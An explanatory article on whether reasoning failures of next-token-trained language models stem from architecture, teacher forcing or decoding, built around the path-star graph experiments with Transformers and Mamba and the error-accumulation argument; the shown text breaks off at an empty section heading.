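# Whether Reasoning Limits of Next-Token Prediction Come from the Architecture or the Training Objective

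## The training objective, the architecture and decoding

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which may be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Most current models generate text by predicting one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Their developers train them on much the same task, predicting the next token from the beginning of a passage. *Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an experimental analysis of a rival method, still describes next-token prediction as the dominant paradigm.

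Highly capable language models can fail at planning problems that look trivial. In a well-known example from *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024), two quite different networks, a Transformer and Mamba, do no better than guessing when asked to find a path through a small graph. Researchers have blamed such failures on the architecture, on the training objective, and on decoding, because a model cannot take back a token once it has written it. Writers often use "next-token prediction" to mean all three, and the disagreement is hard to follow or settle without separate names for them.

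### Training and generation

For example, the prompt $x$ might be "58 + 67 =". The correct answer, 125, then consists of three tokens, one for each digit: $r_1 = 1$, $r_2 = 2$ and $r_3 = 5$.

To generate an answer, the network takes the prompt as input and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule then picks one token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities. The program appends that token to the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text. This loop is called autoregressive generation.

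During training, the network normally receives the correct earlier digits from the training example instead of its own earlier outputs, and the target at each position is the correct next digit. Researchers usually credit this method, called teacher forcing, to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). The table compares the inputs during training and decoding for a model that writes a wrong second digit.

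| Digit | Input in training | Target in training | Input in generation | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 58 + 67 = | 1 | 58 + 67 = | 1 |
| Second | 58 + 67 = 1 | 2 | 58 + 67 = 1 | 3 |
| Third | 58 + 67 = 1 2 | 5 | 58 + 67 = 1 3 | 5 |

The inputs differ only in the last row. In training, the input for the third digit contains the correct 2, whatever the network would have predicted there, while in generation it contains the network's own 3. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a study of the internals of large models, mentions that teacher forcing also lets the network compute its predictions for all positions in parallel, since the whole correct answer is available in advance. Generation has to proceed one token at a time.

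The quantity that training minimises, the loss, is the negative log-probability of the correct tokens, summed over the $L$ tokens of the answer and averaged over the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid x, r_{<i})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights of the network and $r_{<i}$ for the correct answer tokens before position $i$. Gradient descent lowers the loss by changing the weights in many small steps. Suppose that at some point in training the network gives the three correct digits probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.8. The loss on this example is then 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.223 = 1.139, which is also the negative logarithm of 0.32, the probability of the whole answer. The sum weights all tokens equally, so reducing the loss on the third digit lowers the total as much as an equal reduction on the first, even in a task where only the first token requires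 a hard decision.

Training under teacher forcing never gives the model an input like "58 + 67 = 1 3", in which it has already written a wrong digit. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this mismatch between training and generation can produce errors that accumulate quickly along the generated text. The problem is usually called exposure bias, because training never exposes the model to its own mistakes. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) cites work on both sides, then defines exposure bias as an accumulation of errors and finds that models trained by teacher forcing do suffer from it. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) treats it as a question of generalisation and observes that a model with enough capacity can match the training distribution under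 teacher forcing. On that view, the mismatch matters only to the extent that the model has learned its probabilities imperfectly.

### How a Transformer and Mamba carry information forward

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer for machine translation. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 of them in the base version), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer every position computes three further vectors, which the paper names a query, a key and a value. The layer takes the dot product of one position's query with the keys of the others, converts the results into weights that sum to one, and outputs the average of the values under those weights:

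$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each layer runs several of these attention calculations in parallel, eight in the original transformer. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately.

In the sum of 58 and 67, the model has to produce the first digit of the answer at the equals sign. Attention gives that position direct access to the tokens of both numbers, and would do so even if a thousand other tokens stood in between. But when each lookup depends on the result of the previous one, the lookups have to happen in successive layers, because a layer's result is available only to the layers above it. The fixed number of layers therefore limits how many dependent lookups the model can do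 in one forward pass.

The original Transformer had an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder for the translation. Most language models now keep only the decoder. Its attention mask sets the weight of every later position to zero, so each prediction can depend only on the tokens before it. Without the mask, training on all positions in parallel would be pointless, because each position could copy its target from the input.

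Mamba, the design of Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, does without attention. It is a state-space model, a type of recurrent network that carries a state of fixed size along the sequence and updates it at each token. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, write out the update in the simpler form that its successor Mamba-2 uses:

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \gamma_t B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t$$

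The state after token $t$ is $h_t$, the layer's input is $u_t$ and its output is $y_t$. The number $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the old state that the layer keeps. If it stayed at 0.9, about 35 per cent of a token's contribution would remain ten tokens later, compared with about 0.1 per cent if it stayed at 0.5. The factor $\gamma_t$ scales the new input, $B_t$ determines how that input enters the state, and $C_t$ determines what the layer reads out of the state.

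In Mamba these quantities depend on the current token. Gu and Dao call this selection, and it is their main change to earlier state-space models, which applied the same update at every step and so had difficulty keeping relevant tokens while discarding irrelevant ones. They explain that attention, by contrast, does not compress the text. During generation, a Transformer stores keys and values for all the text so far, so its memory use grows with every token. A recurrent model uses a fixed amount of memory, but it can use only what its state has retained. To add 58 and 67, for example, Mamba must still have the relevant digits in its state when it reaches the equals sign. According to Lahoti and colleagues, Transformers remain the industry standard, though some large hybrid models now include Mamba-2 layers.

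Both networks obey the causal constraint, which lets a position use only what comes before the token it predicts. *Machine Learning* (2025), a lecture note, points out that a recurrent block satisfies this constraint as it stands, whereas an attention block needs the mask. Both networks also have limited depth. Mamba updates its state once per token, but each update is linear in the previous state, and the number of layers does not grow with the difficulty of the problem. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a twelve-layer version of each network from scratch, with the same variant of gradient descent, the same learning rate and the same loss under teacher forcing.

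### What the chain rule guarantees

The usual defence of next-token prediction rests on the chain rule of probability. For an answer of three tokens, the rule is

$$P(r_1, r_2, r_3 \mid x) = P(r_1 \mid x)\; P(r_2 \mid x, r_1)\; P(r_3 \mid x, r_1, r_2)$$

The same factorisation holds for answers of any length. As Bachmann and Nagarajan point out, it follows that a predictor whose probability for each next token equals the true conditional probability will reproduce the original distribution exactly when sampled token by token. This covers every distribution over sequences, including novels whose authors chose the ending before writing the first page. So the fact that people do not compose text from left to right does not prove that a next-token predictor cannot imitate the result.

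The chain rule places few constraints on how a predictor works internally, but the predictions may require a lot of computation. A person adding 58 and 67 on paper finds the 5 first, carries 1, and writes the leading 1 last. A predictor that writes the leading 1 first must already have worked out the carry into the hundreds column. The chain rule guarantees that a correct probability for that digit exists (here, 100%), but does not determine how much computation is needed to find it. The factorisation is available for any ordering of the variables, as *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) states. The digits could also be written from right to left, in which case the first prediction would need only 8 + 7.

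So the guarantee is only that an ideal predictor exists, with no bound on its size or running time. For a real network to answer correctly, some setting of its weights must solve the task, training must find such a setting, and generation must turn the resulting probabilities into a correct answer. A task that meets the first condition is expressible by the architecture, and one that meets the second is learnable. A failure at the third step is a failure of execution.

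A model can be unable to express a distribution even though the chain rule holds. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, prove that for some distributions the next-symbol probabilities are too hard to compute. Their proof uses the satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether any assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but the probability of the next symbol sums over all possible continuations, so knowing it can amount to knowing whether a solution exists. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no autoregressive model can represent such distributions at every length unless its size or its running time per token grows faster than any fixed power of the length. More data and more training do not help. The result applies to both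 Transformers and Mamba, but it concerns problems that are hard for every known algorithm, so it does not explain failures on easier tasks such as adding two numbers or following a few edges in a graph. Each architecture also has narrower formal limits of its own.

The evidence on learning is mixed. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, give a stronger argument for next-token prediction than the chain rule does. They prove that optimising next-token prediction over a recurrent network yields a model that closely approximates the training distribution. If the model continues a held-out document from some point for $k$ tokens, no algorithm of bounded description length that examines only those $k$ tokens can tell the continuation from the real one. The network size needed grows only polynomially with $k$, whatever the length of the document. A model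 with low next-token loss therefore also captures longer-range structure. But the theorem assumes that the loss has been successfully optimised. It does not establish that gradient descent gets that far on a particular task, from a particular starting point and with a realistic amount of data, and this is the step that Bachmann and Nagarajan dispute.

In a failure of execution, by contrast, a model predicts each digit correctly almost every time when its input contains the correct earlier digits, yet gets many long answers wrong. Its knowledge of the task is nearly sound, but small errors accumulate over the length of the answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that an external program might rescue such a model by checking its steps and going back when one is wrong. If instead the model predicts the first digit at chance on new problems of the kind it was trained on, it has no sound plan for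 such a program to recover. Measuring accuracy token by token, with correct earlier tokens in the input, is therefore the natural way to tell a failure of execution from the others. Telling a failure of learning from a failure of expression also requires a proof or an explicit construction of weights that solve the task, or a different training method that gets the same network to solve it.

These categories classify failures, and a single cause can involve more than one of them. Exposure bias, for example, shows up in execution but comes from the choice of inputs in training. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) contrasts it with label bias, a distortion in models whose probabilities must sum to one at every step. Changes to training may relieve exposure bias, but label bias may be harder to overcome because it comes from properties of the model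 itself.

### Separating the possible causes

A critic who blames "next-token prediction" may mean the loss, teacher forcing, left-to-right order, decoding that cannot revise, the causal constraint, or the data. These usually all occur together, but researchers can change each one while keeping most of the others fixed.

The loss determines which tokens the network has to predict from each position. Developers can train the network to predict the next two tokens instead of one without changing its architecture. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) does this with a simplified Transformer on a graph of two paths with three nodes each. Next-token training fails on this graph, while training on two tokens succeeds. Since the network is the same in both cases, the failure cannot be due to the network being unable to represent the solution.

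Teacher forcing is a choice about inputs that can be changed without changing the loss. Scheduled sampling, which Bengio and colleagues proposed as a remedy for exposure bias, trains the model on inputs that randomly mix correct tokens with tokens sampled from the model. In the sum, the network might have to predict the final 5 after "1 3". The objective is still the log-probability of the correct next token, as *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) makes explicit, and only the tokens on which the prediction depends are different. An experimenter who finds that scheduled sampling cures a failure has therefore learned something about teacher forcing but little about the loss.

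The order of the output tokens is easier to change than the loss, the teacher forcing or the network. If the model writes the answer 125 as 5, 2, 1, those three stay the same, but it no longer has to work out the carries before writing the first digit. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small Transformer on three-digit addition, it learned from fewer samples with the answer reversed.

Decoding methods are applied after training and don't change the weights. One can sample several answers and keep the best, or have a program discard a bad step and try another. Such methods can make better use of what the network has learned. *Diffusion Language Models* lists the inability to revisit earlier tokens as one weakness of left-to-right generation, but adds that autoregressive models have still achieved state-of-the-art results.

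Next-token prediction does not require a causal mask, though the two are easy to confuse because the mask makes parallel training possible. *ENTP* (Ewer, Chae and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that predicts one next token from the text so far but has no mask, so every position in that text can draw on every other. The vector for 58 can depend on the 67 that follows it, which is impossible in an ordinary decoder. The network must recompute everything for each new token, so the time to generate a sequence of $n$ tokens grows with $n^3$ instead of $n^2$. Ewer and colleagues prove that, at a given size, each design can express some functions that the other cannot. The unmasked network also performs more computation per token, so its successes alone do not show that the mask limited the ordinary decoder.

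Training data can differ in more than the number of examples. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) argues that the choice of inputs is as much a form of supervision as the choice of targets. Frydenlund distinguishes the tokens the model must predict, the answer tokens it receives as input, and the contents of the prompt. The layout of the prompt can matter a great deal for a network under the causal constraint. In Frydenlund's experiments on the graph task, small Transformers failed when the edges were fully shuffled but learned the solution when the edges of each path appeared in order in the prompt. Although the change was to the data, the result showed that the causal constraint accounts for part of the difficulty.

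An experiment that varies one factor can thus provide evidence about another, and some experiments implicitly vary several at once. Replacing a Transformer with Mamba is a comparatively well-controlled change, because it replaces attention over the whole text with a fixed-size state but keeps the loss, teacher forcing, token order and training data the same. If both networks then fail in the same way, neither the peculiarities of attention nor a lack of memory in the recurrent state is a likely explanation. The comparison doesn't show which shared feature is responsible. It could be the training objective, but it could also be the causal constraint or limited depth, which are part of both architectures.

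## One planning task that both Transformers and Mamba fail

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task whose answer contains a single decision, so that a failure would be easy to locate. Each example is a small graph, which they call a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead away from one start node. The goal is the last node of one of those paths. The network reads the whole graph as a list of edges, followed by the start and the goal, and must write out the path between them.

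### A graph with two paths

Take two paths of four nodes each, counting the start node that they share. One runs 12 → 7 → 31 → 58 and the other 12 → 44 → 90 → 23. The labels are arbitrary numbers. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, always with the node nearer the start first:

44→90, 7→31, 12→44, 90→23, 31→58, 12→7; start 12, goal 58.

The correct answer is 12, 7, 31, 58. The table shows what determines each of these tokens when the network trains under teacher forcing.

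| Target | Answer tokens already in the input | What determines the target |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | none | The prompt names it as the start |
| 7 | 12 | The goal, since edges lead from 12 to both 7 and 44 |
| 31 | 12, 7 | The edge 7→31 |
| 58 | 12, 7, 31 | The edge 31→58 |

If the goal were 23, the node after the start would have to be 44. This node, the first node for short, is the only one that requires a choice. The paths never branch again, so each later node is reached by following the only edge onward. A network that picks the first node at random and then follows the edges will write the correct path half the time here, and with probability $1/d$ when there are $d$ paths. This is the chance level in all the experiments on this task.

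To do better, the network has to connect the goal with the first node before writing that node. It could follow every path outwards from 12 and see which one reaches 58, but working backwards is simpler. Only one edge ends at 58, and it begins at 31. Only one edge ends at 31, and it begins at 7. This takes two lookups here, three when each path has five nodes, and eighteen when each has twenty. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) likewise points out that predicting the first node looks like one ordinary next-token prediction but contains a lookahead that gets deeper as the path gets longer. The network has to do all this work internally, because intermediate results such as 31 appear in the answer only after the first node.

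### The Clever Hans cheat

Under teacher forcing, the input for the target 31 already contains the correct 7. The network can find 31 by locating the edge that begins with 7 and copying its other end, and it can find 58 from 31 the same way. A Transformer can do this with one attention head, called an induction head, which searches for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came after it.

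Bachmann and Nagarajan named this rule the Clever Hans cheat, after a show horse that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The horse was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues, and it answered wrongly when the trainer was absent. In the path-star task, the correct earlier tokens serve as the cues.

Edge-following is a correct rule for these graphs, since it produces the right path when given the right first node after the start. It is a cheat only in the sense that it fits most of the answer without using the goal. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 100 labels has a loss of about 4.6 per token, or about 18 on the four tokens of the example. If it then learns to copy the start, follow edges, and divide its probability equally between 7 and 44, the loss falls to zero on three of the tokens and to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the first node. Rules that ignore the goal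 therefore account for almost all of the possible improvement. With $d$ paths, the remaining loss is $\ln d$.

Neural networks tend to fit simple patterns before complicated ones, so Bachmann and Nagarajan expected models to learn the edge-following cheat early in training. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), which proposes a different model for such tasks, describes the same sequence of events, with the cheat appearing soon after training begins. More examples would not prevent this, because edge-following fits every example the task can generate.

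### The indecipherable token

The harm is that the later tokens no longer help the network learn the solution. If the network had to predict 31 without seeing the 7 before it, it would have to work from the prompt, and the easiest way would be one lookup backwards from the goal. Predicting 7 would then take one more lookup of the same type. The network would thus learn the backward solution from the later targets one step at a time, starting with the easiest.

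With the 7 in its input, the network can get 31 by following an edge forwards, so it doesn't need the backward lookup. Once it predicts 31 with near certainty, that target stops contributing to learning. The gradient of this loss with respect to the network's output scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it shrinks to zero as the probability of the correct token approaches 1. Only the first node still produces a substantial gradient.

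The first node alone provides little training signal. To predict it, the network needs the whole chain of lookups. If the lookup from 58 returns the wrong node, all the following lookups start from the wrong place and the result is arbitrary. A network that has learned some of the steps therefore has about the same loss as one that has learned none, so the gradient gives little indication of how to improve. Bachmann and Nagarajan call the first node an indecipherable token for this reason. They also give a formal version of the argument, in which the search takes time exponential in the number of steps under certain assumptions. *The Belief State Transformer* finds that the task left after the cheat is at least as hard as learning parity, which means learning to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones.

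If the set of training graphs is fixed, the network can still reduce its training loss by memorising the first node of each graph. It then fits the training data perfectly but does no better than before on a new graph.

### The experiment

For each graph shape, Bachmann and Nagarajan generated 200,000 examples, with node labels drawn at random from 100 values. The test graphs had the same number of paths and the same path length as the training graphs, but new labels and a new order of edges. A failure on the test graphs therefore can't be explained by their being longer or larger than the training graphs. Memorizing the training graphs would not help either, because two paths of five nodes allow about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal, not counting different edge orders, according to a formula in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund,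 2024).

They tested three networks. Two were the twelve-layer models trained from scratch: Mamba, with vectors of length 784, and a Transformer called GPT-Mini, with vectors of length 384. The third was GPT-2 Large, a 36-layer Transformer that OpenAI had pretrained on a large amount of web text. They then trained it further on the task. They trained Mamba and GPT-Mini for up to 500 passes through the data to rule out grokking, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training data. GPT-2 Large usually fitted the data after about ten passes.

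The next table gives the percentage of test graphs on which each network generated the whole path correctly, one token at a time. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Chance | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 Large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
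| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 |

On the first four graphs, every result is within two percentage points of chance. Neither pretraining nor tripling the number of layers made a difference, and the networks did as badly on paths of five nodes as on paths of twenty.

To test for the cheat they had predicted, Bachmann and Nagarajan then gave the network a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first node and let it continue. In the example with goal 58, if the input contains 12 and 44, a network that follows edges regardless of the goal will continue with 90 and 23 and end at the wrong node. The middle columns below show how often each network followed the path from the given node exactly to its end. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node.

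| Graph | Cheat, GPT-Mini | Cheat, GPT-2 Large | Cheat, Mamba | First node only, GPT-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 99.7 | 99.8 | 97.6 | 50.2 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 100 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 50.4 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 18.9 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 99.8 | 99.8 | 95.9 | 10.4 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 |

The cheat scores show that all three networks had learned to follow edges on every graph except the largest, but not that edge-following caused the failure. A wrong first node never occurs in training, so a network that always chose the right one might well also follow the edges from a wrong one, which would give it the same high score.

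The first-node test helps distinguish between two ways the cheat could have kept the network from learning the first node. Learning to follow edges might have left the weights in a state where the network could no longer learn the first node, although it would have learned it easily if trained on that node alone. Or the first node might be too hard to learn alone, so that the network needed the help from later tokens that the cheat took away. GPT-2 Large stayed at chance even when there were no later tokens to cheat on, which supports the second explanation.

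But this test removes the cheat by removing the later targets, so it cannot show that those targets would have helped the model learn. Testing that requires keeping the later targets while hiding the correct tokens from the input, as in teacherless training. With that change, GPT-2 Large learned several of the graphs.

On the graph with twenty paths, GPT-Mini and Mamba scored zero, well below the 5 per cent they could have achieved by picking a first node at random and following the edges. According to Bachmann and Nagarajan, all the models struggled even to fit the training data. GPT-Mini and Mamba also scored zero with the answer reversed, when no token requires a choice, so they had not learned to follow edges and the cheat can't explain their failure. It is puzzling that GPT-2 Large wrote 3.5 per cent of the paths correctly but had a cheat score of zero, because a network that can complete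 some paths from its own first node should also complete some from a random one. The evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from the other four graphs.

### Replications

Frydenlund repeated the Transformer experiment in 2024 with a smaller network of six layers and ten times as many training examples. The edges appeared in a new order on every pass through the data. For each number of paths from two to five, Frydenlund trained the network eleven times from different random starting weights, because some early runs on modified versions of the task had succeeded and others had failed for no apparent reason. All 44 runs on the original task failed. Another 44 runs with the first node as the only target also failed, which extends Bachmann and Nagarajan's result to a small Transformer without pretraining.

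In all of these failed runs, the loss on new graphs diverged from the loss on the training graphs. This is a sign of overfitting, and it raised the possibility that memorisation was the real problem. A training set of 200,000 or even two million graphs covers only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, so a network can find many accidental associations between labels and first nodes.

In the 2025 experiments, Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training, 100 million in total, so that the network had no fixed set to memorise. An eight-layer Transformer still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. Overfitting may make the task harder, but the task is hard even without it. According to Frydenlund, a network that fails to learn which first node to choose gives all the possible first nodes equal scores, which is the best prediction it can make without using the goal.

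Other groups have found the same thing while testing alternatives to next-token training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reuses the original 200,000 fixed examples and 100 labels, and reports that models trained by next-token prediction struggle with the task. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), an autoregressive model fitted the training data on graphs of five paths with five nodes each, but its accuracy on new graphs stayed at chance.

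All these replications used Transformers, so the evidence for Mamba still comes mainly from Bachmann and Nagarajan's own runs. Frydenlund speculated in 2024 that LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, might represent the paths better because they are not restricted to comparing tokens in pairs, but did not train one. No one has yet extended the comparison to networks that combine attention with a recurrent state.

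Nagarajan later tested Mamba again, on a different version of the task, in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). The team first reproduced the original failure with a Transformer, then removed the graph from the prompt. The network instead had to memorise one huge graph in its weights from examples of single edges. It also trained on complete paths to three quarters of the end nodes. Each test prompt contained only an end node whose complete path had never appeared in training. Transformers and Mamba both did well, with up to 100 per cent accuracy on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. They succeeded even when they trained on only the first node of each path.

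Noroozizadeh and colleagues attribute this to how the networks store the graph. During memorisation, the vectors for the two ends of a path become similar, so the network can find the first node with a single comparison instead of a chain of lookups. Both architectures can therefore learn the first node from next-token training. Their success depends on whether the graph is stored in the weights or given in the prompt, with a new graph each time.

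### What the agreement between the networks rules out

Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that the failure comes from next-token prediction during training, not from the architecture or autoregressive generation. The comparison between GPT-Mini and Mamba supports part of this. Earlier theoretical work had traced reasoning failures to properties of Transformers, such as self-attention or the lack of recurrence, but Mamba fails too, so these are unlikely causes here. Mamba's limited memory is also an unlikely cause, because its cheat scores of about 96 per cent or more on the first four graphs suggest that its state retained the edges, at least well enough to look one up from its starting node.

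The similar scores don't show that the Transformer and Mamba fail for the same reason. Any network that follows edges but can't use the goal will score $1/d$, whatever prevents it from using the goal, so the two networks could have had different difficulties and still produced nearly identical columns in the table. To show that the cause is the same, researchers would have to remove it from both networks and see both recover.

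Bachmann and Nagarajan's interventions only partly achieve this. Teacherless training brought GPT-2 Large close to 100 per cent accuracy on several graphs and GPT-Mini on the smallest, but Mamba scored zero on every graph it was tested on. Reversing the answer worked for all three networks on the four smaller graphs, which Bachmann and Nagarajan take as confirmation that the architectures can express and learn the backward solution.

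Success with reversed answers shows only that the network can do the lookups one at a time. It writes 58, then 31, then 7, and each token becomes part of the input for the next prediction. In the original task it must do all the lookups before it writes the first node, and a network with too few layers might manage the reversed task but not the original. For the Transformers, there is other evidence that the architecture can express the solution. A network that learns the task by teacherless training must be able to find the first node from the prompt alone, and Frydenlund proved in 2024 that at least one Transformer with a causal mask can solve the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments provide no equivalent evidence for Mamba. Its failure on the original task could be a failure of learning, like that of the Transformers, but the experiments don't rule out the possibility that a twelve-layer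 Mamba is unable to express the solution.

The causal constraint is the most obvious candidate among the features that the two networks share. In the example, the edge 7→31 comes before 31→58 in the prompt, so the network can carry forward the information that 7 leads to 31 and combine it with the later edge. If the edges came in the opposite order, it would have to carry information about 31→58 forward to 7→31 instead. Frydenlund points out that a causal network has to learn a separate rule for each order, and both orders occur often in a shuffled list. This fits the finding that small Transformers could learn the task once the edges of each path appeared in sequence.

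In Bachmann and Nagarajan's prompts, the goal comes after the graph, so a causal network has to process all the edges before it has any information about which path matters. Frydenlund tested the effect of this order in 2024 by putting the goal first. With shuffled edges, the Transformer still failed in every run, so the position of the goal cannot be the whole explanation. Frydenlund concluded from the 2024 experiments as a whole that teacher forcing is a problem for this task only when it is combined with a causal model.

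The networks also shared an optimiser and training data. All the graphs in a given experiment had paths of equal length, so there were no shorter paths from which a network could have learned the first lookups. In an online *FAQ* about the paper, one of its two authors writes that a model trained on graphs of varying complexity would be expected to solve the task. If so, the failure depends on the uniformity of the data as well as on the objective. Their effects are hard to separate because a network can get the same help from either the later answer tokens or shorter graphs.

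### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish the Clever Hans cheat from the more familiar shortcuts that neural networks often learn. For example, a network that learns to multiply may rely on the fact that the first digits of two numbers largely determine the first digits of their product. That correlation is between the problem and its answer, and it exists however one trains the network. The Clever Hans cheat relies on a correlation between earlier and later parts of the answer, which the network can use only because teacher forcing puts the earlier parts into its input. The familiar shortcuts also tend to work until the problems change, such as when the numbers get longer, whereas the networks in the path-star experiments fail on the same kind of graphs they trained on.

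Bachmann and Nagarajan add that their argument does not depend on the Transformer, while much of the earlier work on shortcuts does. The Mamba scores support this for the cheat, but the paper used only GPT-2 Large to test the claim that the first node is too hard to learn on its own.

They also acknowledge that they have no formal proof that teacher forcing causes the failure and that they did not test very large models. They mention several ways a network might learn the task. It might have learned path-finding step by step during pretraining, or it might process a picture of the graph. It might also join edges in parallel, combining single steps into double steps and double steps into quadruple ones, which would spare it from learning a long sequence of separate operations. A large model that solves a path-star problem in its prompt therefore does not refute their claim, which is about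 what happens when a developer tries to teach a model a new skill from demonstrations by next-token training. The *FAQ* gives the same answer to readers who had tried such prompts.

Bachmann and Nagarajan also do not know how many other tasks are affected. The path-star graph is an extreme case because each node after the first fully determines the next. In most tasks, such as addition, the earlier part of an answer reveals only some of what follows. If the sum of two random digits has a leading 1, the second digit is 0 in 20 per cent of cases and 8 in only about 2 per cent. The leading digit helps, but the network still has to do the addition to get the second digit right. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that such hints explain why reversing the answers sped up learning in their addition experiment, where teacherless training also helped. They could not identify the cheat precisely, and it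 slowed learning without preventing it, a much milder effect than on the graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan's most ambitious extrapolation is to fiction. They imagine a story in which the hero's friend turns against him and loses the fight. The friend then reveals that he was a double agent, had orders to attack, and failed on purpose, and his information allows the hero to win. The story's author must have had the explanation in mind when writing the betrayal. Under teacher forcing, a network receives the betrayal, the defeat and the confession as input before it has to predict the explanation, so it may fit the explanation by simple deduction. Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the explanation would then no longer train the network to set up a betrayal, and that a model trained on thousands of novels would introduce twists at random and generate contrived resolutions afterwards.

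They did not test this and acknowledge that doing so would be difficult. Frydenlund, who found several small changes that make the path-star task learnable with ordinary next-token training, calls the extension to more complex planning tasks unfounded or at least extremely limited. The analogy is weak mainly because a story leaves more uncertain than the graph does. In the graph, node 7 can only be followed by 31, so the loss on 31 can fall to zero without the network using the goal. In a story, a betrayal and a confession leave many explanations possible, so a network that has learned the easy deductions still has loss to reduce, and therefore more to learn, when it predicts the rest.

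The *FAQ* concedes that the striking failure requires paths that don't branch, and that language is different in this respect. Its more modest concern is that models may eventually recover from such cheats but waste data and computation first.

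## Does the inability to backtrack explain the failure?

A model that begins the path to 58 with node 44 instead of 7 cannot erase the 44 and has to continue from it. Even if it follows every later edge correctly, it reaches the wrong end. Language models were criticized before the path-star experiments for being unable to undo a mistake during autoregressive generation, and this limitation seems to explain the failure without any reference to training.

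### The argument from accumulating errors

The criticism became widely known in 2023. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, an early study of GPT-4, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reported failures in arithmetic, summarisation and creative writing that they put down to a lack of planning. One task was a poem whose last line had to repeat the words of the first in reverse order. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the criticism a formula the same year, in a talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, then for an answer of $L$ tokens

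$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-\epsilon)^L$$

Dziri, Lu and colleagues applied similar reasoning in *Faith and Fate* (2023) to compositional tasks such as long multiplication, where later steps use earlier results and one wrong digit can make the final answer wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) lists the argument's premises: accuracy is constant from step to step, each step is independent of the others, and the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the answer.

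If each token has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer is entirely correct with probability $0.99^{200}$, or about 13 per cent. Suppose a program detects every wrong token immediately and lets the model try again, with the same 1 per cent chance of error. A token then ends up wrong only if both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 cases, so the whole answer is correct about 98 per cent of the time. The benefit depends heavily on what share of errors the program detects. The table assumes that the program raises no false alarms.

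| Errors detected | Remaining error rate per token | 200 tokens all correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 13% |
| Half | 0.505% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 0.109% | 80% |
| All | 0.01% | 98% |

Even without retries, the formula sets no fixed limit on length. Sinha and colleagues rearrange it to find the number of steps $H$ that a model with accuracy $p$ per step can complete with probability $s$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

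A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, that rises to about 690 steps. Small improvements in accuracy per step can therefore make a model capable of much longer tasks.

The formula also depends on what counts as an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives a more general version, in which errors add up until the text leaves a band of tolerance around the right answer. If only an exact match counts, as with a sum or a path through a graph, one wrong token makes the answer wrong. In an essay, many next words are acceptable, so $\epsilon$ has to be the chance of a serious mistake, which is much harder to measure.

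### Error rates over long outputs

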